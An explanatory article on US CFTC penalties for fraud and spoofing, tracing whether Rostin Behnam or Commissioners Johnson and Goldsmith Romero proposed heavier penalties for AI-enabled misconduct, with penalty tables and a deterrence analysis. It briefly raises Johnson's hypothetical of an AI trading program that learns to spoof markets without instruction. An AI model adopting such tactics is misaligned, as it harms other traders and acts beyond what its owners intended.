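# Rostin Behnam and the call for heavier penalties for AI-enabled fraud and market manipulation

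## How the CFTC punishes fraud and manipulation

In 2024 two members of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Kristin Johnson and Christy Goldsmith Romero, proposed larger penalties for fraud and market manipulation committed with AI than for the same misconduct without it. The idea is sometimes attributed to Rostin Behnam, who chaired the agency at the time, but he is not known to have proposed it in any speech or testimony. How much the proposal would change depends on the penalties the CFTC can already seek.

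### The agency and its chairman

The CFTC regulates US markets in derivatives, contracts such as futures, options and swaps whose value depends on the price of something else. A wheat farmer who fears a fall in prices can sell a futures contract today to fix the price of grain that will reach the market in six months. Speculators with no interest in wheat trade the same contracts, and people who don't trade on an exchange use the resulting prices as a reference for their own deals. The agency does not supervise ordinary cash sales of wheat or bitcoin in the same way, but it can pursue fraud and manipulation there too, as Spafford, Liverpool and Rinderer (2025), three lawyers in private practice, explain in *What You Should Know About the CFTC, Part 2*.

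When full, the Commission has a chairman and four other commissioners. The President appoints them to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commission*. Seats can stay empty for long periods. At the start of December 2026, Chairman Michael Selig was the only sitting commissioner, and two nominees were awaiting a vote of the full Senate, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Agriculture Committee Advances Two CFTC Nominees as Blockchain Association Urges Confirmation* (2026).

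The CFTC's chairman has more power than the other commissioners. Under the U.S. Code, the chairman alone exercises the executive and administrative functions: appointing and supervising staff, dividing the work among them and spending the budget, within priorities the Commission has approved. In practice the chairman also sets the agenda and, like any commissioner, can give speeches and testify before Congress. But the Commission must vote to adopt a rule, bring an enforcement case or accept a settlement, and the chairman has only one vote.

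CFTC commissioners vote even on penalty changes over which the agency has no discretion. In January 2025 the agency raised its maximum penalties by about 2.6 percent for inflation. Behnam, Johnson, Goldsmith Romero, Summer Mersinger and Caroline Pham all voted in favor, according to the voting summary in the CFTC's *Annual Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties To Reflect Inflation* (2025). A commissioner's speech calling for heightened penalties therefore did not change anyone's penalty.

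### Fraud, manipulation and spoofing

The CFTC enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which contains several overlapping bans on fraud and manipulation. The bans differ in the conduct they cover and in the state of mind (scienter) that the government must prove, such as intent or recklessness.

The main fraud ban, in the U.S. Code's *Contracts designed to defraud or mislead* (2024), applies to anyone who cheats another person in connection with a futures contract or swap, willfully gives that person a false report, or willfully deceives them "by any means whatsoever". A typical offender takes customers' money for a trading fund and spends it. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud, because the speaker must have known the statement was false or, as courts have read the ban, been reckless about its truth. Recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care.

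Congress added a broader ban in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information* makes it unlawful to use "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap, a futures contract or a sale of a commodity in interstate commerce. Spafford and colleagues trace the wording to the main anti-fraud provision of U.S. securities law. The CFTC implemented the ban through Rule 180.1, under which reckless conduct is enough for a violation.

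Market manipulation in the older sense means deliberately creating, or trying to create, an artificial price, one that supply and demand would not have produced. A trader might buy up most of the grain available for delivery, so that others who have promised to deliver grain must pay whatever the trader asks. A separate paragraph of the same section, together with Rule 180.2, covers this conduct. The CFTC must prove that the trader specifically intended to produce an artificial price; recklessness is not enough. For a completed manipulation, it must also prove that the price was artificial and that the trader caused it. It does not have to prove either of these for an attempted manipulation.

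The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders routinely and lawfully cancel orders for good reasons, so the offense depends on what the trader intended when placing the order.

A hypothetical trade shows how spoofing makes money. Suppose one crude oil futures contract covers 1,000 barrels, the best bid is $70.00 a barrel, and the best offer is $70.05. A trader wants to sell 50 contracts.

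1. Selling at once would mean accepting $70.00. The trader instead offers the 50 contracts at $70.05 and waits.
2. The trader then enters orders to buy 1,000 contracts at $69.98 and $69.99, just below the best bid, where sellers are unlikely to reach them in the next few seconds.
3. Other traders, many of them running automated systems, see a long queue of buyers. They expect the price to rise and buy at $70.05 while they can.
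4. Once the 50 contracts have sold, the trader cancels every one of the buy orders.

The extra five cents on 50,000 barrels comes to only $2,500, so a spoofer has to repeat the scheme to make much money. In a September 2023 complaint, summarized by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the CFTC alleged that Andrew Serotta of Logista Advisors placed hundreds of large spoof orders in crude oil and natural gas futures over about four months in 2020.

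These bans apply whatever technology the offender uses. A swindler who clones a relative's voice to win a customer's trust has deceived that customer, as has one who forges a letter. Scienter, the required state of mind, is harder to prove. If a trading program developed a spoofing pattern without instruction, the CFTC would have to find a person who intended the cancellations, or rely on Rule 180.1 and show that someone recklessly let the program run.

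### The penalties in force

The CFTC can bring a civil case in its own administrative forum or in federal district court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people facing civil penalties for fraud have a right to a jury, which pushes contested fraud cases into federal court. The ruling changed little for the CFTC because, as Spafford and colleagues point out, it had routinely brought its fraud and manipulation claims in federal court for two decades.

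In either forum, the main sanction is the civil monetary penalty, a fine separate from any repayment of victims and from criminal punishment. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or triple the offender's monetary gain, whichever is greater. Congress set a higher fixed sum for manipulation and attempted manipulation, and inflation adjustments have since raised all the fixed sums. The current figures below come from the CFTC's table in the eCFR, *Inflation-adjusted civil monetary penalties*, and apply to violations since November 2, 2015.

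| Violation | Forum | Fixed sum in the statute | Current fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, spoofing and most others | CFTC administrative case | $140,000 | $206,244 |
| Fraud, spoofing and most others | Federal district court | $100,000 | $227,220 |
| Manipulation or attempted manipulation | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,487,712 |

The figures date from January 2025 and remain in force. Agencies normally update them every year from the October price index, but the government shutdown of autumn 2025 left the country without an index for that month. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to go on using the 2025 amounts. (Exchanges and their staff face a different scale, with a fixed sum of $1,136,100 for violations other than manipulation.)

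Spoofing falls under the first two rows of the table unless the CFTC also proves manipulation or attempted manipulation. The agency can often allege one of these alongside spoofing, because a spoofer usually wants to mislead others about supply and demand.

Under the U.S. Code, a court can also order restitution, which repays victims for losses the violation caused, and disgorgement, which takes away the offender's gains. Disgorgement applies whether or not the victims can be identified, which matters in a spoofing case where thousands of strangers saw the false orders. The court can issue an injunction against further violations as well. In an administrative case, the CFTC can order restitution to customers, ban the offender from trading on regulated markets for as long as it sees fit, and suspend or revoke a professional registration. An offender who does not pay an administrative penalty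 on time automatically loses market access.

The Justice Department handles criminal punishment. A person who manipulates a price, or who knowingly violates the fraud or spoofing bans, commits a federal felony and faces a fine of up to $1,000,000, up to 10 years in prison, or both. A convicted person is also normally banned from CFTC-regulated markets for at least five years. The yearly inflation adjustment does not apply to the criminal fine, which can be small compared with the civil penalty for a large fraud. Prosecutors have also charged spoofers under the general wire fraud statute.

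### What a gain of $2 million can cost

If a trader makes $2 million by spoofing and a federal court treats the whole scheme as one violation, the maximum penalty is triple the gain, or $6 million. This is true whether or not the CFTC proves manipulation, because $6 million exceeds both the fixed sum for manipulation ($1,487,712) and the one for other violations ($227,220). The fixed sum sets the maximum only when the gain is below $495,904 in a manipulation case or $75,740 in other court cases.

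However, the maximum applies to each violation, so the number of violations can matter more than the gain. At $2,500 per round, the trader in the oil example would need 800 rounds to make $2 million. The next table assumes that the gain is divided evenly among the violations.

| Violations | Gain from each | Triple that gain | Maximum without manipulation | Maximum with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
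| 1 | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $6,000,000 | $14,877,120 |
| 800 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $181,776,000 | $1,190,169,600 |

With ten violations, triple the gain from each is $600,000. That is more than the ordinary fixed sum, so the maximum is ten times $600,000, the same $6 million as before. But $600,000 is less than the fixed sum for manipulation, so the maximum in a manipulation case is ten times $1,487,712. With 800 violations, the fixed sum is larger in both columns, so the gain no longer affects the maximum.

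A court would be unlikely to fine anyone $1.2 billion for a $2 million scheme. But the penalty sections contain no rule for counting violations, and a lawyer could argue for one per order, one per trading day or one per scheme. Automated trading makes it easy to repeat an offense quickly, and for anyone who does, the existing ceiling is already so high that it hardly constrains the CFTC. The ceiling is more restrictive for a single large fraud, where the maximum penalty is triple the gain.

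### Choosing a sum below the ceiling

The amounts above are maximums, and the Act sets no minimum penalties for these violations. The U.S. Code requires the CFTC to consider whether an administrative penalty is appropriate "to the gravity of the violation", but leaves the agency to decide what makes a violation grave. The parallel section on exchanges also listed the offender's net worth as a consideration until Congress removed it in 1992.

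The CFTC's enforcement staff recommend penalties to the Commission and have explained their approach in published advisories. In October 2023, while Behnam was chairman, they announced that they were raising their recommendations where necessary to deter both the offender and others, and that they would treat earlier violations as an aggravating factor. Davis Wright Tremaine warned clients to expect higher penalties than in similar past cases. In February 2025, when Pham was acting chairman, the staff issued a new advisory that offered larger penalty reductions to firms that report their own violations, cooperate with investigators and repair the damage, and that included for the first time a matrix for calculating the reduction, according to Yatter, Vazova and Westphal (2026), in *How Selig May Approach CFTC Agricultural Enforcement*.

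CFTC penalties vary widely. Yatter and colleagues list $550,000 against Walleye Capital for spoofing in soybean-related futures, $3 million against Ceres Global Ag for attempted manipulation of oats futures, and $16 million against Kraft and Mondelez in a wheat manipulation case that took seven years to settle. Easterday Ranches, a cattle operator in Washington State, had claimed to own and feed hundreds of thousands of cattle that did not exist. In 2021 a court ordered it to pay $233 million in restitution and a $30 million civil monetary penalty. If the company gained about as much as its victims lost, the maximum penalty was near $700 million, more than 20 times what the court imposed. A co-owner later received an 11-year prison sentence, a $1 million civil penalty and a permanent trading ban.

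The use of AI is not among these published factors. It could still make a violation graver if, for instance, a voice-cloning tool let one swindler reach ten thousand customers instead of fifty. But the penalty would then rise because of the number of victims, and a swindler who reached as many by telephone would have no claim to a smaller penalty.

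## What Behnam said about AI and fraud, 2023 to 2025

Between November 2023 and January 2025, Behnam spoke about AI in several speeches and before Congress. He wanted the CFTC to find out how firms were using AI before writing any new rules, to use AI to catch spoofing, and to warn the public about AI scams. By the end of 2024 he was calling the agency's approach "technology-neutral", meaning that the same rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. He did not call for heavier penalties in any of the remarks on AI described below.

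### Catching spoofers

Behnam (2023) gave a detailed account of the agency's plans for AI in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the 2023 U.S. Treasury Market Conference*, a speech he delivered on November 16, 2023, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the speech was about Treasury futures and market data.

Behnam said enforcement staff already used large data sets and advanced analytical techniques to look for spoofing. Their algorithms had identified several potential cases, and enforcement actions had followed. Some of the cases involved cross-market spoofing, in which a trader places false orders in one market to move the price in a related one. This is harder to spot because an investigator who looks at only one of the markets may see just canceled orders in the first or an ordinary sale in the second.

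Behnam expected that adding AI to the existing algorithms would make the detection of unlawful trading faster and more accurate. The AI model that the agency had started using that summer was for a simpler task, finding anomalies in the data that exchanges report so that analysts could spend less time cleaning it.

The amount of data the agency receives helps explain his interest. In written answers printed in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Hearing for the Purpose of Receiving Testimony from the Honorable Rostin Behnam* (2024), he said it received more than 15 billion records a day. Some data sets, such as the orders that traders send to exchanges, had been so large that staff struggled to analyze them on the agency's old computers. Investigators need these order records to investigate spoofing, because a successful spoof order never becomes a trade.

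Better detection can also deter people. Behnam's plans would make offenders more likely to be caught, while a heightened penalty would make their punishment more severe.

In the same speech he announced that staff would soon form an AI task force, which he expected to publish a request for comment in the new year. The agency would use the responses to decide whether it needed new guidance or rules. He said he would "move forward only after gathering information and data", consulting those affected and evaluating the risks.

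### The request for comment and the scam warning

CFTC staff issued the request on January 25, 2024, with a deadline of April 24. Although it was a staff document, Behnam endorsed it in the press release (CFTC, 2024), saying it would help the agency evaluate the need for "future regulation, guidance, or other Commission action".

In the request, CFTC (2024) staff asked 20 questions, the first eight about how firms were using AI and most of the others about risks. Question 13 dealt with market manipulation and fraud. Staff started from the premise that AI increasingly allowed bad actors to commit more sophisticated fraud. They cited Daniel Gorfine, a former chief innovation officer of the CFTC, who had discussed voice cloning in testimony to a Senate committee in September 2023. They then asked:

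- whether the spread of AI increases the risk of manipulation, fraud or other illicit activity in the CFTC's markets, and how firms have responded
- what policies, if any, the agency should consider in addition to existing rules
- whether AI might make it harder to enforce the bans on fraud and manipulation
- what firms that use AI in trading decisions do to keep it out of manipulative schemes
- how firms use AI to detect manipulation or fraud.

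Staff did not ask about penalties, although anyone could have suggested them in response to the question about additional policies. The question about enforcement matters to the case for heavier penalties because, if AI halved the chance that the CFTC would catch a given fraud, doubling the penalty would roughly restore the expected punishment. In early 2024 the agency was still asking whether AI had any such effect.

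Elsewhere in the document, CFTC staff observed that AI, like other tools, changes how people carry out an activity but not the activity itself. They were writing about the risks that regulated firms have to manage, such as system failures and breaches of consumer protection law, not about how to punish fraud. But their observation is close to the technology-neutral approach that Behnam later described.

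The CFTC's Office of Customer Education and Outreach also published an advisory that day warning the public about AI-driven fraud and scams. Such a warning can help people avoid fraud, but it does not change the penalty for committing it.

### Deterrence, in a speech that also covered AI

On January 26, 2024, Behnam spoke to derivatives lawyers from the American Bar Association in Naples, Florida. Behnam (2024), in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the ABA Business Law Section*, took his theme from *Gran Turismo*, a film about a video game player who becomes a professional racing driver. He said AI, like a place at the film's driving academy, offers great opportunities, but a driver who crashes a real car cannot press a reset button. He repeated that the request for comment would help the agency understand the risks and decide whether to act, and he also mentioned the scam warning.

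His strongest language about punishment came later in the speech, in a separate section on the 2023 enforcement record. He said the enforcement program ensured that bad actors were "dealt with in a manner that motivates compliance and incites deterrence", and that anyone who broke the rules, endangered other traders or harmed customers would be "flagged and taken out". His main example was crypto. The CFTC had brought 47 actions involving digital assets in fiscal year 2023, more than 49 percent of all the actions it filed.

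Behnam did not mention AI in the speech's passage on deterrence. His remarks there applied to all offenders, as did the staff's announcement three months earlier that they would recommend higher penalties where deterrence required it. A reader would have to combine that passage with the one on AI to find a call for heavier penalties for AI-enabled fraud, and Behnam did not combine them.

### Questions from Congress

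On March 6, 2024, Behnam appeared before the House Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. His written statement, *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam* (2024), has one paragraph on AI, which covers the request for comment, the scam warning and the agency's own use of the technology.

In the same statement, he asked Congress for authority over the cash market in digital commodities such as bitcoin, and for more power to make firms verify their customers' identities and guard against money laundering. He also asked for changes to the fund that pays for whistleblower awards and customer education. His requests did not include authorization for heightened penalties.

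Committee members questioned him about AI several times. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon asked what the agency was seeing in AI-driven fraud and how large the threat was. According to the House Committee on Agriculture transcript, he answered that "it is a bit early", and he gave no figures or examples of fraud. He instead discussed the large financial firms that were already using AI and were often reluctant to reveal how. He said the agency would gather information first and might then issue a rule, an advisory or guidance. He wanted to move quickly, but not so quickly that a new policy did not fit how firms used the technology.

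David Scott of Georgia, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Behnam whether he saw dangers in AI. Behnam agreed "100 percent" and said that the agency had not ruled out any policy option but was still gathering facts. He told another member that he had not decided in advance what role AI would have in the markets.

Behnam came closest to proposing legislation in his reply to John Rose of Tennessee, who had asked about quantum computers and feared that traders might use them for manipulation. Behnam turned to AI. He said that the core principles, the broad standards that the law sets for exchanges and other regulated bodies, already dealt with some of the problem because they require markets to be free from fraud and manipulation. But he said the technology was so new that the agency, and "potentially this Committee legislatively", had to look closely at what to do about it. He did not say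 what Congress might change, and he did not mention penalties.

At the same hearing Behnam applied technology-neutral reasoning to decentralized finance, in which people trade through automated software and there may be no company in charge. He argued that anyone offering derivatives still had to follow the law, even if the platform had no chief executive or headquarters. In a written answer he added that the CFTC had found only that the platforms were not exempt from its rules, and had never found the technology itself illegal.

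Three months later, on June 13, 2024, Behnam told Senate appropriators that the agency's staff were still reviewing the comments on AI to learn "what, if any, policy changes are needed" (Behnam, 2024, *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the Subcommittee on Financial Services*). He requested $74 million for the enforcement division, $5.5 million more than in the 2024 budget. Part of the increase would pay for new technology and training to help staff identify misconduct earlier.

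### The staff advisory of December 2024

The review led to an advisory, Letter No. 24-17 (CFTC, 2024), which four of the agency's divisions issued on December 5, 2024. They addressed it to the firms and institutions registered with the agency, including exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and swap dealers.

In its press release, the CFTC (2024) described the advisory as a reminder of the obligations that firms already had under the Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC regulations, and it imposed no new ones. BakerHostetler's *CFTC Issues Advisory Related to Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the areas the advisory covers, including trade matching, market surveillance, settlement, risk management, recordkeeping and customer protection. An exchange that uses AI to watch for manipulation, for instance, has the same duty to prevent it as one that relies on human analysts.

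Lawyers told their clients much the same. DLA Piper's *CFTC issues advisory on use of AI in regulated markets* (2024) calls the advisory nonbinding, and Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cautions that it is neither a compliance checklist nor a substitute for a firm's own risk assessment. A nonbinding staff document could not have created a heavier penalty, and staff did not write this one for unregistered swindlers, whom the general bans on fraud already cover.

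In *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, Behnam (2024) called the CFTC staff's advisory on artificial intelligence "a measured first step" and an example of the agency's technology-neutral approach. The staff also described firms' existing obligations as technology-neutral, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Behnam left room for new policy or regulation, since staff would keep watching for risks that might justify it.

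In this statement, Behnam connected deterrence with the agency's own use of AI. He said that its strategy for data and AI would help staff monitor risk, watch the markets and "enforce to deter unlawful trading behavior". He said nothing about heavier penalties for offenders who use AI.

On January 8, 2025, Behnam gave what he described as his last official remarks as chairman, *Keynote Address of Chairman Rostin Behnam* (Behnam, 2025). He said the AI plans he had announced in 2023 were well under way. Over the past year, 300 of the agency's roughly 700 employees had trained in data science, programming or cloud-based tools. He again described the advisory as technology-neutral and encouraged further discussion of AI's risks and benefits.

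### Did Behnam call for heightened penalties?

The evidence suggests that the idea came from Johnson and Goldsmith Romero, not Behnam. He did not call for heightened penalties in his Treasury conference or bar association speeches, his written testimony of March and June 2024, his oral or written answers to the House committee, his statement on the advisory, or the passage on AI in his January 2025 speech.

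These texts are an incomplete record of what Behnam said. He offered to take questions after the bar association speech, but the published text does not include them, and his prepared testimony of June 2024 does not include his answers to senators. He could also have raised the idea at another hearing, at an industry conference or in an interview. But it would be odd for a chairman to favor such a change and leave it out of both his requests to Congress and his main statements on AI.

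The mistake, if it is one, is easy to understand because Behnam led the agency when his colleagues made their proposals, and news reports often treat a commissioner's view as the agency's. Gilman (2025) recounts in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets* that he and Johnson also issued separate statements supporting the advisory on the same day, so a reader could easily credit one with the other's views.

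### Can a technology-neutral regulator punish AI use more heavily?

Behnam's technology-neutral approach does not settle whether heightened penalties are a good idea, because he used "technology-neutral" to describe the obligations of regulated firms, which are separate from penalties. The law could forbid spoofing in the same words for everyone and still allow a larger fine when the spoofer used AI. Criminal law often works this way. Robbery is a crime with or without a gun, but many legislatures punish armed robbery more severely.

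Neutrality is still in some tension with heavier penalties for using AI. Suppose two traders each place 500 spoof orders and make $100,000, one by hand and the other with an AI program. If neutrality extends to penalties, they should pay the same. A heightened penalty would make the second trader pay more for an offense that did no more harm. Its supporters would need to justify the difference, perhaps with evidence that AI offenses are usually harder to detect or easier to repeat. But the CFTC can already weigh such features without mentioning AI, just as it can weigh the number of victims.

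A penalty tied to AI also requires a definition of AI, which a technology-neutral rule does not need. In the request for comment, CFTC staff used the definition in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by humans. The staff acknowledged that the line between AI and ordinary algorithms is hard to draw, and asked whether traders draw one and where it should be.

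Under the broad definition, even a simple program that places and cancels orders by fixed rules might count as AI. The heightened penalty could then become the normal penalty for spoofing, because so much trading is automated. The staff cited a 2017 estimate by J. Christopher Giancarlo, then the CFTC's acting chairman, that automated trading made up as much as 70 percent of regulated futures markets. A narrower definition would avoid this problem but give defendants a reason to argue that their software was not AI.

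## The commissioners who proposed heightened penalties, 2024 to 2025

While Behnam was still gathering facts about AI, two of his fellow commissioners wanted the CFTC to consider tougher enforcement. In January 2024, Goldsmith Romero suggested that the agency might need new powers. Johnson explicitly called for heightened penalties in February and was still calling for them in July 2025, two months before she left the agency.

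### Goldsmith Romero's suggestion

Goldsmith Romero sponsored the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee, whose members include AI experts from outside the agency. The committee met in the second week of January 2024, about two weeks before CFTC staff issued their request for comment. Nelson (2024) reports in *Tech advisory committee begins to mull impact of AI* that Goldsmith Romero suggested the CFTC might need powers similar to those a recent Senate bill would give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy's bill would allow triple penalties for securities violations that rely on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI.

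Her suggestion was tentative, and Nelson does not report which of the bill's powers she wanted for the CFTC. She may have meant the triple penalties, the provision that would make it easier to prove an offender's state of mind, or both.

She also asked whether the committee should recommend best practices for regulated firms, which is closer to what it later did. In May 2024 the committee released a report with five recommendations, according to a CFTC press release (2024). None of the five concerns heavier penalties. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC's Report Calls for Engagement and Development of AI Risk Management Frameworks*, the committee advised the CFTC to consult the industry, develop ways to manage AI risks, review its current rules, coordinate with other agencies and build up its own knowledge of AI.

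### Johnson's speech of February 23, 2024

Johnson had studied AI in financial markets as an academic before she joined the Commission. She presented her proposal at a New York City Bar Association symposium on emerging technology, after telling the audience that her remarks were her own. Johnson (2024), in *Speech of Commissioner Kristin Johnson*, urged the CFTC to consider three measures:

- a survey of how market participants use AI
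- heightened civil monetary penalties for people who abuse AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or otherwise disrupt them
- a task force of eight federal financial regulators, including the CFTC and the SEC, to coordinate their approach to AI.

She asked the Commission to "consider introducing" heightened penalties for people who "intentionally use AI technologies" to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade the agency's rules. She added that such use may warrant a larger civil monetary penalty "in certain circumstances".

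Johnson did not say what those circumstances were, how much larger the penalty should be, or how the CFTC would introduce it. Early in the speech she encouraged "the adoption of regulation" that imposes heightened penalties, which sounds like a new rule. Later she said that the agency's statutes already provide for heightened penalties in many cases, so she may have thought that existing law was enough.

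The penalty would apply only to intentional use, so it would miss some of the most novel cases. In the same speech, Johnson imagined a trading program that discovers a link between spoofing and higher returns, and asked what would stop it from adopting the tactic. If the program's owner never wanted it to spoof, it is hard to say that the owner intentionally used AI to spoof. Johnson discussed this risk as a compliance issue, separately from her penalty proposal.

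Her main example of AI-enabled fraud was a theft of $35 million. Thieves cloned the voice of a company director and used it to call a branch manager at the company's Japanese subsidiary in Hong Kong. They told him to transfer the money for a pending acquisition. He recognized the director's voice from earlier calls and had emails that seemed to confirm the deal, so he sent the money.

The case shows how AI can defeat an ordinary safeguard, since many people would trust a familiar voice more than an email. But Johnson did not connect the theft to derivatives or the sale of a commodity, so the CFTC might have had no authority to pursue it. If a swindler used the same trick to get a customer to fund a fake trading account, that would fall within the agency's jurisdiction.

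Johnson argued that the penalties would deter misconduct. She wanted people who might use AI to break the rules to know in advance that it "will not be worth the cost". She also said that AI makes it harder to prove intent, but a larger fine does not solve that problem. The CFTC would still have to prove the fraud, and under Johnson's wording it would also have to prove that the offender used AI intentionally.

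### How the proposal changed

Johnson repeated the call in a single sentence at New York University on April 10, in *Keynote Remarks by Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at NYU AI Convening* (2024). Two weeks later she spoke at a conference of the Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade body for the derivatives industry. In *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at FIA L&C Panel* (2024), she listed heightened penalties first among three measures. She replaced the survey on the list with a principles-based framework, meaning broad standards instead of detailed rules, but she still wanted a survey.

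She told the FIA audience that both surveillance technology and penalties had to keep pace with innovation. Her example was Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used an algorithm to flood the Chicago Mercantile Exchange with sell orders. Sarao had written to his programmers that he wanted to "spoof" the market down, which gave the CFTC unusually direct evidence of intent. Her wording best fits offenders like him, provided his algorithm counts as AI.

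Johnson defended the idea most fully on May 2, 2024, at another meeting of the Technology Advisory Committee. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (2024), she argued that AI could make fraud and manipulation harder to detect. She also reasoned that a heightened penalty may be appropriate where AI makes an offense graver by increasing its "scope, sophistication, or potential damage", because the Commodity Exchange Act ties a penalty to the gravity of the offense and the CFTC's enforcement manual makes gravity the primary consideration.

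This version is easier to defend than February's because it gives a reason for treating AI differently and excludes cases where AI made no difference. It also changes less, since enforcement staff could already consider the harm to victims. Considering sophistication might add something if staff would otherwise have overlooked it.

Johnson relied on Justice Department policy for support. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, had announced that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for "offenses made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI". According to CoinGeek's report on Johnson's statement, Monaco justified the policy by comparing AI with a firearm, since criminals who use guns also receive stiffer sentences for the added danger. The comparison does not appear in the CFTC's text of the statement.

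The comparison with guns works better for some uses of AI than for others. A gun makes almost any robbery more dangerous, because someone could get shot. Voice cloning can enable a theft that would otherwise fail. But using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email hardly makes the fraud more dangerous. Monaco's wording and Johnson's test of gravity would both exclude this case.

In May Johnson also asked for an AI Fraud Enforcement Task Force within the CFTC. She described it the next day in a speech at a symposium held by the law firm Sidley Austin and Rutgers Law School. The task force would consist of lawyers and investigators from several offices of the enforcement division, according to The Block's *CFTC Commissioner Johnson proposes AI recommendations, looping in DeFi* (2024). Johnson had called heightened penalties "a crucial step" but "not a cure-all", and a specialist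 team could improve the chance of catching offenders.

On December 5, 2024, the day of the staff advisory on AI, Johnson asked for "a formal policy of enhancing penalties". *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets* (2024) lists this among the steps the Commission could take immediately, so she apparently did not think it had to wait for Congress. She used firmer language than before, calling for a "zero-tolerance approach" and predicting that larger penalties would "stymie the proliferation of misconduct", although she also wrote that they "may serve as a deterrent".

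In December she was particularly worried about swindlers who use deepfakes to sell fake investments to vulnerable people. But in one of the cases she cited as evidence of the threat, the defendants had allegedly misrepresented their use of AI to investors. A penalty for intentionally using AI might not apply to someone who only pretends to use it.

Johnson did not mention heightened penalties in her January 2025 speech at Davos, *Remarks of Commissioner Kristin Johnson at the Global Blockchain Business Council*, though she again asked for an AI task force in the enforcement division. In February, Pham, by then acting chairman, instead cut the division's task forces from nine to two, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

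Johnson called for heightened penalties again on July 8, 2025, at a George Washington University conference on AI and regulation. In *Remarks Of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson At George Washington University* (2025), she said she would "continue to call" for them and otherwise reused her February 2024 wording almost unchanged, including the limits to intentional use and "certain circumstances". She did not repeat her May 2024 argument about gravity.

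Johnson also said in July that the CFTC could tackle AI-related misconduct with its existing legal tools. Her example was a $1.7 billion penalty against a South African company that claimed to trade bitcoin with its own AI program, which did not exist. Her two positions are compatible, because a law can cover an offense and still punish it too lightly. But a record penalty against a company with no AI is weak evidence that the CFTC needs larger penalties for people who use it.

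By the time of this speech, the proposal had little chance of adoption. Behnam, Mersinger and Goldsmith Romero had left, so Johnson would have needed the support of Pham, the only other remaining commissioner. Johnson left in September.

### Would larger fines deter AI-enabled fraud?

Johnson argued that penalties should rise because AI makes misconduct harder to detect. She did not present a model, but her argument could rest on the standard economics of deterrence, in which an offender compares the gain from a fraud with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

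Suppose a fraud would bring in $1 million. To deter it, the expected fine must exceed $1 million. If half of such frauds are fined, the fine must exceed $2 million, because half of $2 million is $1 million. If AI helps offenders hide and only one in five pays, the fine must exceed $5 million.

| Chance that the offender pays | Fine needed to cancel a $1 million gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million |
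| 50% | $2 million |
| 20% | $5 million |
| 10% | $10 million |

For simplicity, the "fine" here includes everything the offender pays, such as disgorgement. If a court treats the fraud as one violation, the maximum civil monetary penalty is triple the gain, or $3 million, and disgorgement adds $1 million. The $4 million total is enough when the chance of paying is above 25 percent. At 20 percent, even the largest penalty now available for a single violation would be too small, and the CFTC would have to prove more violations, rely on prosecutors to seek prison, or ask Congress for a higher ceiling.

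AI can also weaken deterrence by making fraud cheaper. In May 2024 Johnson quoted a Treasury report's prediction that generative AI would reduce the cost, complexity and time of attacks on financial firms. Suppose the $1 million fraud costs $300,000 to stage by hand and $50,000 with AI. The profit rises from $700,000 to $950,000. If the fraudster has a 50 percent chance of paying the fine, the amount needed to deter the fraud rises from $1.4 million to $1.9 million.

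The calculation supports a larger fine only if AI makes offenders harder to catch or fraud more profitable. Johnson offered no estimate of either effect for the CFTC's markets. AI could also help the agency catch offenders, as Behnam hoped it would with spoofing. The victim of a cloned voice usually finds out that the money is gone, so the harder task in such a case may be identifying the thief.

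A more general objection is that, in research on crime, the certainty of punishment has tended to deter people more than its severity. Offenders may not see a 20 percent chance of paying $5 million as equivalent to a 40 percent chance of paying $2.5 million, even though the expected cost in the simple model is the same. Someone who is confident of escaping will give little thought to the size of the fine, and may not even know what it is. On this view, the CFTC should put its effort into surveillance and investigators.

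Much of the deterrence research concerns street crime and prison, so it may apply less to trading firms, whose lawyers follow the agency's penalties closely. In October 2023, CFTC staff worried that some firms saw penalties as a cost of doing business, and Johnson cited their advisory in support of her proposal. Better detection also takes money and time, so a larger fine may be the quicker remedy when new technology lets offenders hide. The CFTC can pursue both better detection and larger fines, as Johnson asked.

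The reply is most convincing for firms that have assets and want to stay in business, and weaker for anonymous swindlers. A thief overseas who has already spent the money is no more likely to pay $5 million than $2 million, and the deepfake investment schemes that worried Johnson in December 2024 may well attract such offenders.

### Press coverage

Most reports correctly credited the proposal to Johnson. Nicodemus (2024), writing in Compliance Week the day after the FIA speech, named her as the commissioner who favored higher penalties. The Block did the same in May and noted that she limited the proposal to people who "intentionally" use AI. The law firm Orrick attributed the July 2025 version to her in *CFTC Commissioner discusses AI in financial services* (2025) and kept her cautious wording that AI use "may warrant" a larger penalty.

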